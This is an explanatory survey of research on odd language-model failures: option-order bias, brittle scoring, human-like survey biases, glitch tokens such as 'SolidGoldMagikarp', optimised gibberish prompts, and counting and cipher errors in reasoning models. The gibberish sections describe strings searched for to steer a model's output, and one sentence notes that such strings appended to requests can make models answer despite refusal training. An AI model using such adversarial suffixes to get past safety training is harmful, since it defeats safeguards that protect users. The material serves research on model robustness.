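A model that often answers "A" may prefer the letter itself or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated these two preferences in GPT-3.5. With the options lettered in the usual order, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points on MMLU. They then shuffled the letters, so that "B" might stand beside any of the four options. The standard deviation barely changed, at 5.1 points, so the imbalance followed the letters. When they removed the letters, the standard deviation fell to 1.0 point.

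This suggests that GPT-3.5 was biased mainly toward certain letters. But removing the letters also changed the task, because the model then had to write out the whole option. Some other models, including llama-30B, still showed a considerable imbalance without letters, so they seem to have been biased toward certain positions as well.

Zheng and colleagues describe the effect with a formula much like the one for output probability:

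P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × belief in the option beside it

In an example from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, GPT-4 changed its answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when the options were reordered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's odds are 3 to 2 for "hen house" based on the content of the answers, and 2 to 1 for the letter A over C based on the letters alone.

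- With "hen house" at A, the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 for "hen house" and 2 × 1 = 2 for the window.
- With "hen house" at C, they are 3 × 1 = 3 for "hen house" and 2 × 2 = 4 for the window.

The answer changes although the model's belief does not. If the belief favoured "hen house" by 9 to 1, the model would choose "hen house" in both orders. A moderate preference for a letter or position therefore changes only the answers the model is unsure about, which is essentially what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose. Their evidence is that, when asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order mattered. The result would be more convincing alongside the figure for questions on which order made no difference.

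*Consider, Then Choose* measured uncertainty directly, as the share of questions on which a model gave no option a probability of at least 0.9. For Gemma 4 12B, this share rose from 7% to 29% as the number of options rose from 2 to 20. Qwen3-8B was uncertain on roughly as many questions, but shuffling the options changed its uncertain answers more often. Order can therefore change an answer when a model is uncertain, but how often it does depends on the model.

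A user may not notice the uncertainty in an answer that depends on order. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reasoning model answered each question in four orders. When its usual answer changed with the order, it was right only about 44% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.85.

A more basic cause is that nothing in an ordinary transformer guarantees the same answer for every order of the options. The model receives the set of options as a sequence, and the vectors it computes for each option depend on that option's position and the text before it. Training can make a model likely to give the same answer for all 24 possible orders of four options, but does not guarantee it.

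Some methods guarantee that the order of the options can't affect a model's output. Hanna and Feng showed models one option at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100, so the options had no order. The models often gave two options the same score, and for Llama 3.1 8B the rule for breaking ties decided whether 21.2% of the MMLU answers were right. The method also did 12 to 23 points worse than ordinary prompting on questions with options such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the others. Another method they describe, Set-Based Prompting, removes the effect of order by changing the attention and the position information, and it leaves accuracy about the same.

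Averaging a model's probabilities over all 24 orders would also work, but it takes 24 runs per question. Averaging over the four rotations takes only four, but it guarantees much less because most reorderings are not rotations. In *Consider, Then Choose*, one model's answers on a set of newsgroup posts changed slightly more often with this kind of averaging (7.3%) than without it (6.3%).

### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the effect?

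Many of these experiments compare the probabilities of the possible answers as the next piece of text, or check whether the output begins in the expected way, instead of using the model's full answer. A model that would have written "The correct option is B" may then be marked wrong for its phrasing, even when B is correct. *Look at the Text* (2024) pointed out that research on option order had looked only at the first token, and compared first-token results with the answers that models write out.

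*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on seven models and six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. With the usual scoring by probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the right one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions also gave stable scores, so the improvement does not depend on using a model as the marker.

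The objection considerably weakens the results of Sclar and colleagues, because they mostly ranked the options by probability. Their other method, which gave even larger spreads, was just as rigid because it checked only the beginning of the output. The objection may also explain part of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's performance in *Brittlebench* when quotation marks or line breaks surrounded the prompt. It does much less to explain the flips that Hanna and Feng found, because they identified each model's choice from its written output. Hua and colleagues did not change the order of the options.

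Hua and colleagues' own check by human markers also shows that a model's accuracy can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. The markers read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 88% on SimpleQA, where the markers read GPT-4.1-mini's answers. Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates matter little, but on 12% to 48% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Rigid scoring seems to explain most of the spread they examined, but not all of these changes.

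### Order and wording in surveys of people

People also answer differently when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In written surveys, they tend to choose options near the top of the list. They tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and their answers can depend on whether a question says "forbidden" or "not allowed". These effects appear mostly in questions of opinion, which have no right answer. They are therefore more comparable to a model's choices when it judges two similar texts than to its answers on an exam.

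In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models show the same response biases as people when answering surveys. They made 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research surveys, each with an original and a changed version. Some changes were of kinds that influence people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding "don't know". Others introduced typos or scrambled the letters inside words, as in "Do you thnik that pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons". Nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, answered each version 50 times.

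No model reproduced all five of the human effects tested, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of the typos and scrambled words. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still changed its answers to the questions used to test three of the five effects. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, were less sensitive than the base models to the changes that influence people and more sensitive to misspellings.

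Tokenization may be part of the reason. A reader easily recognises "thnik" as "think", but a model receives different tokens for the two strings, so the change is larger for the model than for the reader.

The evidence about people in this comparison is weaker than the evidence about models. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier studies and did not give people the same questions. They support the claim that misspellings don't change people's answers with research on how people recognise scrambled words, which is not quite evidence that people's opinions would stay the same. The option letters also complicate the test of order, because a model biased toward the letter A would seem to share the human preference for the top of a list.

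People tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instead tended to answer "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. This may not hold for all models, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some strongly favour "yes" and others "no", and that current reasoning models still have such preferences.

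People are also harder to influence when they are sure of their opinion. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether the same is true of the models, measuring a model's uncertainty by how much its 50 answers varied. In seven of the nine models, uncertainty was unrelated to how much the changed wording affected the answers. This differs from the research on multiple-choice questions, where models changed their answers mainly when they were uncertain. The difference may come from the questions, since a model can learn a fact well enough to give the same answer when the layout changes, but it may have no stable answer on whether private citizens should fly drones.

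## Meaningless strings that change a model's behaviour

Language models react strongly to some strings that mean nothing to people. A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that hardly appeared in training and that the model handles erratically. A gibberish prompt is a string of mostly ordinary tokens that makes no sense to a reader but causes the model to produce an output someone chose in advance.

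### The string that ChatGPT could not repeat

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, and it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and with most strings of this kind it stopped after the opening quotation mark. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions gave stranger answers: it replied that it had not heard, spelled out unrelated words letter by letter, or insulted the user. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

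Each of these strings is a single token. A tokenizer and its model are often trained on different text, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's gets a token that the model hardly ever sees. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed this as a partial explanation because many of the strings looked like usernames or scraps from online shops and game logs. Willison suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that " davidjl" came from a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

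Byte-pair encoding also produces such tokens on its own, because it keeps every intermediate symbol in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains both " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". If the shorter string is nearly always followed by "Fan", the tokenizer merges it into the longer token and the shorter one goes unused.

Training treats an unused token differently as input and as output. As a possible next token, it is always wrong, so every training step lowers its score a little, just as the first step in the four-token table lowered the score of every token that didn't come next. As input, it never occurs, so its vector stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. The model therefore can't interpret the token and has learned never to write it, and repeating it requires both. (In GPT-2, one vector serves for input and output, so training on the output side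 also moves the input vector.)

GPT-2 had trouble with these tokens too, but its behaviour was blander than GPT-3's. In their follow-up, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, gave two sizes of GPT-2 and the independent model GPT-J three examples of a string being repeated, then a string to repeat. These are the success rates that *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports:

| Model | Suspected glitch tokens | English words | Random letters and digits |
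|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column shows that the models don't fail on every unfamiliar string. GPT-J copied every random string, presumably because the tokenizer splits such a string into short pieces that appeared many times in the model's training data.

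Not every token that a model fails to repeat is a glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 tokens that ChatGPT failed to repeat, but they classed 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "bsite" as "website". These word fragments seldom stand alone, and the error looks like the one GPT-4 made when it decoded "owl" as "own", replacing an improbable string with a probable one.

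### Finding glitch tokens in other models

Testing every token with prompts is slow, so Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for the traces that training leaves in the vectors. One sign of an unused token is a very short input vector. Another is the direction of its output vector, because training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. If u is the average output vector of some tokens known to be unused and v is the vector of the token in question, its cosine distance from them is

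distance = 1 − (v·u) / (|v| |u|)

This is 0 if u and v point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that the vectors closely matched how often each token occurred in that text. Testing all 49,575 tokens produced 191 failures, and testing only the 993 most suspicious ones missed just 16 of them.

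Every model tested had some glitch tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of its vocabulary. SolidGoldMagikarp was confirmed as one in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, the model the vocabulary was originally made for. Two models that share a tokenizer come close to a controlled test of whether glitch tokens result from training the tokenizer and the model on different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same collection as the tokenizer, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on different text, had 178.

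Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a much higher count in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, 7,895 among 182,517 tokens. They counted a token if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Models often get the lengths of ordinary words wrong, so this definition probably includes many tokens that occurred in training often enough for the model to learn them.

Newer models have also had glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found new ones in GPT-4o's new tokenizer, several apparently from Chinese advertisements. They found none in the Claude 3 models, but they had to guess candidates from the tokenizer of an older Claude model. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that its method selected were glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3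 and r1* (Willison, January 2025) relayed tests in which DeepSeek's models took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. R1 is a reasoning model, so training a model to reason does not by itself remove the problem.

These tests are all older than the leading models of 2026. Developers can fix a known glitch token fairly easily, and ChatGPT seemed to handle the original ones correctly within weeks of their publication. But new ones can appear whenever a tokenizer and a model are trained on different text.

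### Gibberish that works like a request

Gibberish prompts can't have the same cause, because their tokens are mostly familiar. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for unreadable strings that would make a model respond as it does to ordinary requests. They call such a string the request's evil twin.

Their measure of similarity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two prompts give to the same responses. If p* is the original request, p the gibberish and d a response drawn from the model after it reads p*, then

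D(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

As an invented example, suppose a model gives each of two responses half the time after a request, but gives them 80% and 20% of the time after another prompt. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same for both prompts.

For "Describe the star formation process", the gibberish had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, which had seen only the responses, guessed that the request was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The best kinds of gibberish had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guesses for more than 90% of 100 requests. This is less surprising than it seems, because the program was searching for the lowest divergence and GPT-4 was not, and asking what causes stars to form isn't quite the same as asking for a description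 of the process.

Melamed and colleagues made 100 gibberish prompts for Vicuna, a small open-weight model, each standing in for an ordinary request. They then gave the prompts to other models, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original request.

| Model | Responses with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71 of 100 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
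| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

Gemini Pro did slightly better on these 100 strings than Vicuna, the model they were made for. The strings probably worked on both models because they still contained a good part of the request. If they had exploited some quirk of Vicuna's weights, they should have failed on models from other companies. The strings had started out as readable text, so a model could have answered many of them by picking out the words that survived. One example in the paper, about a car-sharing platform, still contains the phrase "data model for a driver".

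### What the strings contain

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) studied gibberish strings intended to make a model produce one exact sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. On average, about a tenth of the tokens in a string also occurred in the sentence it produced, but strings with more of these shared tokens did not succeed significantly more often. Some strings also contained words related to the sentence's source. Those that led to Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves did not, and some of those that led to headlines contained "news" or "title".

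Cherepanova and Zou also measured conditional entropy, which is lower when each token is easier to predict from the one before it. It was 12.06 for natural prompts, 13.08 for gibberish and 13.35 for random tokens. By this measure, gibberish is about a fifth of the way from random tokens to natural language.

Models respond differently to gibberish designed to control their output than to random tokens. They usually reply to a random string that it makes no sense. When Cherepanova and Zou tried to make models produce random tokens instead of sentences, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. So these gibberish prompts seem to work mainly when the intended output is something the model might plausibly write.

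Cherepanova and Zou cite earlier research which found that gibberish added to the end of a request can also make models answer when they were trained to refuse.

### Which tokens matter

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines such strings token by token. Most of its results are for Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training text is public, and for 208 gibberish prompts that each produced the same continuation as a piece of ordinary text.

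They first deleted whatever tokens they could without changing the continuation. This worked for 73% of the prompts, which lost about a quarter of their tokens on average. The deleted tokens were often digits, punctuation or bits of code. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. In the training text, the pair made up of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first was about as common as pairs in normal writing, while most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the gibberish never occurred.

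One prompt, which contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", led the model to write "attack the body's own tissues." A person who knows some biology might well continue the prompt the same way.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer replacements that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303, because some tokens could be replaced by almost anything. Tokens with few replacements tended to carry meaning. For example, "Iran" could replace "Tehran", and "Irish" could replace "Ireland". The others acted as fillers, which couldn't be removed but could be swapped for many unrelated tokens.

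Gibberish prompts are fragile partly because most of their tokens are needed. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the strings that had worked, and that removing the punctuation broke 97%. If roughly 20% of the tokens are dispensable, as in the experiments on Pythia, deleting one at random should break about 80% of strings. Cherepanova and Zou also used a strict standard, counting a response as a failure if it changed one word of the target sentence.

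Such changes can affect ordinary prompts too. Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete words from natural text without changing the continuation, and the last token was important there too. Melamed and colleagues found that random replacements did more damage to gibberish than to the original requests, but the effect of shuffling depended on the model family. A natural sentence usually contains several clues to its meaning, so losing one does less harm than it would in a string that depends on a few tokens.

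### Does the model read gibberish as language?

Two prompts can produce the same output through different computations. In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues compared activations for machine-generated and natural prompts. They found that the two kinds of prompt often follow distinct pathways through the model, according to Rakotonirina and colleagues.

Cherepanova and Zou plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt in two dimensions. Gibberish, random strings and natural prompts formed separate clusters. The separation between gibberish and random strings is interesting because the two look equally meaningless to people. The separation from natural prompts is weaker evidence, since all the natural prompts consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, and prompts with shared wording would probably cluster anyway.

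*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) argues that models filter out the noise in such strings and infer the meaning from the words that remain. It also reports that models fine-tuned on gibberish versions of instructions did about as well as those fine-tuned on the plain versions. A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, so this result supports the argument only if models do worse when trained on the same answers with random strings in place of the instructions.

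This account is consistent with distinct pathways. A person also reads a telegram differently from a letter, and may have to guess the missing words, but still gets the message from the words on the page.

### Arbitrary behaviour, hidden cues or a few dominant tokens

These results have three main possible explanations. A model may behave arbitrarily when its input is very unlike its training text, the strings may contain real cues that people can't read, or a few tokens may produce most of the effect.

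Many glitch tokens produce responses that are arbitrary but not random. Nothing in "SolidGoldMagikarp" suggests "distribute", and ChatGPT's answer for " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks. But EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* found that the odd responses of GPT-3 models were correlated with those of the base models they were trained from, closely enough to identify which base model each came from. Even a vector that training has hardly changed has a definite value, and the rest of the network responds to that value in its own way. Some glitch tokens also kept a trace of meaning. When asked to repeat "Skydragon", for example, GPT-3 gave responses that included "Dragons".

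The transfer results and the topical words both suggest that gibberish prompts contain real cues. If models reacted to these prompts arbitrarily, their reactions should differ from one model to the next, and a string made for Vicuna would have no reason to get a sensible answer from Gemini.

The idea that a few tokens dominate explains much of the rest, including the role of the last token and why some tokens can be deleted. The other tokens still matter, because most random replacements changed the continuation considerably. The idea is also compatible with the strings containing real cues, since the dominant tokens usually carry those cues.

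The evidence gives the least support to the claim that people can't read these cues. The four researchers on the Pythia study marked which tokens they thought important in each gibberish prompt. The marked tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others, so the researchers were often right. However, they were experts on such strings and already knew the continuation, and it is much easier to see why a string about antibodies led to a sentence about tissues than to predict the sentence.

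### Adversarial images

Computer vision researchers had a similar argument some years earlier. An adversarial image is designed to make a classifier give a wrong label. It may be a photograph with changes too small for people to notice, or a pattern that looks meaningless to people but that the classifier confidently labels as a starfish, for example. The altered photograph resembles a prompt with a harmless format change, and the pattern is closer to a gibberish prompt.

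*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that such errors arise because classifiers rely on patterns that also help them recognise ordinary images. Many researchers had instead seen the errors as quirks of a network that had learned its task imperfectly. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training images so that a classifier would mistake them for another class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that a person would still plainly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures recognised ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance, which would not be expected if the alterations were mere quirks.

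The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, at least in that collection of photographs, but that people don't see or don't use. This is strong evidence for hidden cues in images, but it doesn't show that every adversarial image works this way. It also doesn't necessarily apply to text, where a gibberish prompt often contains cues that people can see once they know where to look.

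In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess how a machine would label an adversarial image. In one experiment, people saw meaningless-looking patterns and chose between the machine's label and another label picked at random. Most people chose the machine's label more often than chance.

Choosing between two labels is much easier than naming the image. A pattern of yellow and black stripes may look more like a school bus than a violin, even to someone who would never call it a school bus. The experiment shows that people can often find the resemblance the classifier responded to. It doesn't show that they would make the same error, because a person could say the picture shows nothing, and most classifiers lack that option.

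### Giving people the same test

Comparing people and models is unfair if the strings were designed for one of them. A program that makes gibberish for Vicuna can test candidates on Vicuna and keep those that work. Nobody can do this with a human reader at anywhere near the same scale, so it is impossible to say whether people would be safe from strings designed for them.

The transfer experiment offers a fairer comparison because Gemini and GPT-4 read strings made for Vicuna, just as a person would be reading strings made for another reader. Researchers could tell people that each string contains a garbled request, ask them to write it out plainly, and rate the results on the same scale from 1 to 3. If people did about as well as GPT-4, responding to these strings would not be evidence that models read differently from people. Researchers would also need to test people without the hint,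 because the models were not told that the text was garbled. A person who received such a message from a stranger would probably ask what it meant, but this difference in behaviour would not necessarily reflect a difference in understanding.

A test modelled on Zhou and Firestone's could check whether people can read the gibberish that makes a model produce one exact sentence. People would see the string and choose between the model's continuation and another string's continuation. If they chose correctly, that would show they can read the string's cues, but not that they would have written the sentence unprompted.

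Glitch tokens are harder to match with a human task. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's original post notes that a person can break an unknown symbol into lines and dots, while a token gives the model no such parts. Someone can copy a Chinese character they have never seen, stroke by stroke. An equivalent test for a person would replace the string with an arbitrary, unexplained code number and ask for the string back. A person would fail that test too, but would be very unlikely to answer "distribute".

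## Which failures persist as models grow and learn to reason

Many of the experiments on these failures used models from 2023 or 2024, and newer models pass some of the same tests. They could be passing for three reasons. A developer may have trained the model on the test question. The model may still have the weakness but compensate by writing out steps or running a program. Or the cause of the failure may be gone.

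Two checks help tell which it is: asking a new question of the same kind, and stopping the model from writing anything before its answer.

| Reason for the improvement | New question, steps allowed | New question, no steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test question | Fails | Fails |
| Written steps or a program | Passes | Fails |
| Cause removed | Passes | Passes |

A model that passes both checks may still have some of the old weakness. Suppose it decodes 99% of ordinary sentences from a cipher and 90% of improbable ones. It is good at ciphers, but the probability of the answer still affects its accuracy. If it decodes 100% of both, the test is too easy to reveal a difference, and the researcher needs harder examples.

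### Strawberry, blueberry and cranberry

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, a blogger asked ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine were right every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes said two or four. The blogger then ran 274 trials asking how many b's are in "blueberry". Most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat often counted three b's instead of two. In one answer it spelled the word "blueberrby" to account for the third.

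This was an informal test, but most of the models were right about both words, so training on the "strawberry" question can't be the main reason for their success, though it could explain GPT-5 Chat's. Reasoning helped only if the model used it to count. In one wrong answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote in its chain of thought that "blueberry" contains one b, without spelling out the word.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports that a user soon got it to find one r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's reporter tried GPT-5.5, which was right about "strawberry" but found two r's in "cranberry". TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have fixed specific cases. That is plausible, but the reporter seems to have asked about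 each word only once, so the wrong answer could be due to chance.

The same announcement claimed that ChatGPT could now solve the car wash problem, but GPT-5.5 advised the reporter to walk. Grok answered that the car has to be there, and added that the question had become a popular test of AI. The question had evidently appeared in Grok's training data or search results, so the answer is little evidence of how Grok would handle an unfamiliar problem of the same kind.

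Such reports continued in June 2026, when *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) described Google's AI Overview finding p's in the word "Google".

### Counting letters in invented words

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) applied both checks in a small experiment reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Before using six commercial models in a study of online shopping, they tested whether the models' reasoning settings made a difference. They asked each model five letter-counting questions, 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on. Three of the words were invented, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those questions.

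The table gives the number of right answers out of 100 for three of the questions with reasoning off. The last column gives the share of answers to all five questions in which the model broke the word into letters anyway.

| Model | r's in "raspberry" | w's in "waspbewwy" | b's in "baspbebbby" | Letters written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 0 | 90 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 9 | 44 | 0.4% |
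| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 | 9 | 100 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.0% |

With reasoning on, nearly all these scores rose to 100. The main exception was GPT-5.4-mini, which reached 81 on "waspbewwy". GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 on that word, so it depended on written steps to get the word right.

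The two Claude models answered all five questions correctly with reasoning on and with it off. But these scores don't show that the cause of the error is gone, because with reasoning off the models usually spelled the word in the visible answer, which is the same workaround in a different place. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that a company's reasoning switch turns off a channel for reasoning but doesn't necessarily stop the model from reasoning. A test of whether the cause is gone has to limit the answer to a bare number.

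GPT-5.4 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. With reasoning off, it hardly ever wrote out letters, yet it usually found all five b's in "baspbebbby", a word it can't have memorised. So it can count the letters of some new words without written steps, but not reliably. Five questions, even repeated 100 times each, are too few to show which words it can handle. Size also matters within a model family. Over all five questions with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was right 76.8% of the time and its mini version 32.6%.

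Much smaller models do badly when they have to answer immediately. Datta and colleagues found that most of the models they tested scored close to chance, but one model in the SyntaxBench study gave the correct length of every string once it could reason.

### Longer texts and familiar puzzles

Working through a problem in written steps fails when there are too many steps, because each one adds a small chance of error, as happened when GPT-4 decoded ciphers. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count how often a character appeared in paragraphs from Wikipedia, and gave them five attempts at each paragraph. OpenAI's o1 got every paragraph right at least once. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, succeeded on 5% of the shorter paragraphs and none of the longer ones, which was worse than several models that do not reason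 before answering.

o1 had its own limit. When it had to count at least three different words in much longer texts, its success rate fell below 40%. People would find this tedious and make mistakes too, though they could mark each word as they went.

Malek and colleagues also tested for memorised cases by changing a few characters in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon.

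Models that solved the famous puzzles well often failed easy versions that resembled them, and often reused steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote an easy version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. The models could therefore do much of the reasoning, but their memory of the original puzzles seems to have interfered.

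### Probable answers in a reasoning model

The effect of output probability should be harder to remove by training on individual questions, because it isn't tied to any particular question. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their earlier study with o1-preview, the first version of o1, leaving out the tasks with many examples because the model was expensive to run.

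o1 did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but it still did better when the right answer was probable. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The effect also appeared in Pig Latin, in reversing lists of words and in swapping articles, although o1 was particularly good at the last of these.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty even when every answer is right.

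The results for task frequency were less clear. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first letter of each word (common) or the second (rare). Earlier models had done far worse on at least some of the rare versions, but o1 scored about the same on both versions of each task. However, many of its scores were so high that the tests left little room for a difference.

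The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It decoded highly probable sentences about equally well whether the cipher used the common shift of 13 or the rare shift of 12, but it decoded less probable sentences better when the shift was 13.

The number of tokens o1 used also differed in two of the five original tasks. It correctly formed 100% of the common acronyms and 99.9% of the rare ones, but used far more tokens on the rare ones. A person would also take longer over an unfamiliar version of a task, so that difference alone isn't inhuman. The drop from 92% to 47% is a better candidate for an inhuman failure, because the rule was the same for every sentence and o1 could write out its steps.

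McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model that writes a chain of thought is still predicting text, so it may favour probable words at each step. It may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

The behavior of two other reasoning models fits the second suggestion. In early 2025, Musawi and Lu asked QwQ-32B to decode ciphers made from nonsense words. It often treated its correct decoding as suspect because the result wasn't English, and it ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with the one text they gave it, but reached the right answer in the end.

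R1 did worse at encoding. It failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". Four of the answers had the right letters but with two neighbouring ones swapped. R1 could get the letters right in its steps and still put them together wrongly, much as GPT-4 had done.

Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write code for the same kind of cipher and ran the code themselves. The code gave the right output every time, for both English and nonsense words, while the answers GPT-4o gave without code were often wrong.

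No known study fully repeats the o1 experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. Current reasoning models may well decode all of these sentences. To find out whether probability still affects them, researchers would have to use longer texts or rarer ciphers until the models began to fail, and compare token counts as well as accuracy.

### Reversed facts: guessing a name and checking it

Written steps help less with a reversed fact, where the missing step is the name itself, unless the model can guess it. The model proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with it, and checks whether it matches the question. Each check runs from the name to the description, the direction the model learned. The chance of success is roughly

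P(the model proposes the right name) × P(it recognises the match)

Suppose there are 120 possible names and the model tries 20 at random. The right name will be among them a sixth of the time. If the model then recognises the match 90% of the time, it will answer 15% of the questions correctly. Better checking won't help when the right name isn't among the 20.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to work this way. They fine-tuned it on invented celebrities, then used reinforcement learning to reward long chains of thought that led to correct answers. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer and Maxwell Alderwood a mystery writer. It went through many other names, and at one point tried Alderwood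 again.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely on such questions, even with 16 attempts at each. The trained reasoning did clearly better, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, well below what the model achieved with all the facts in its context. Chaudhry and colleagues also helped it by adding training exercises in which the model had to produce one of the 120 names at random, so that it would have some chance of proposing the right one.

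Reasoning worked much better when the model could reach the answer by another route. If a model has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it can write down the first fact and go on to the second. On such problems, the model did about as well as when it had all the documents in its context. This ability carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered. Adding worked-out conclusions to the training text is close to training on the test questions, and it helped only with the set those conclusions came from.

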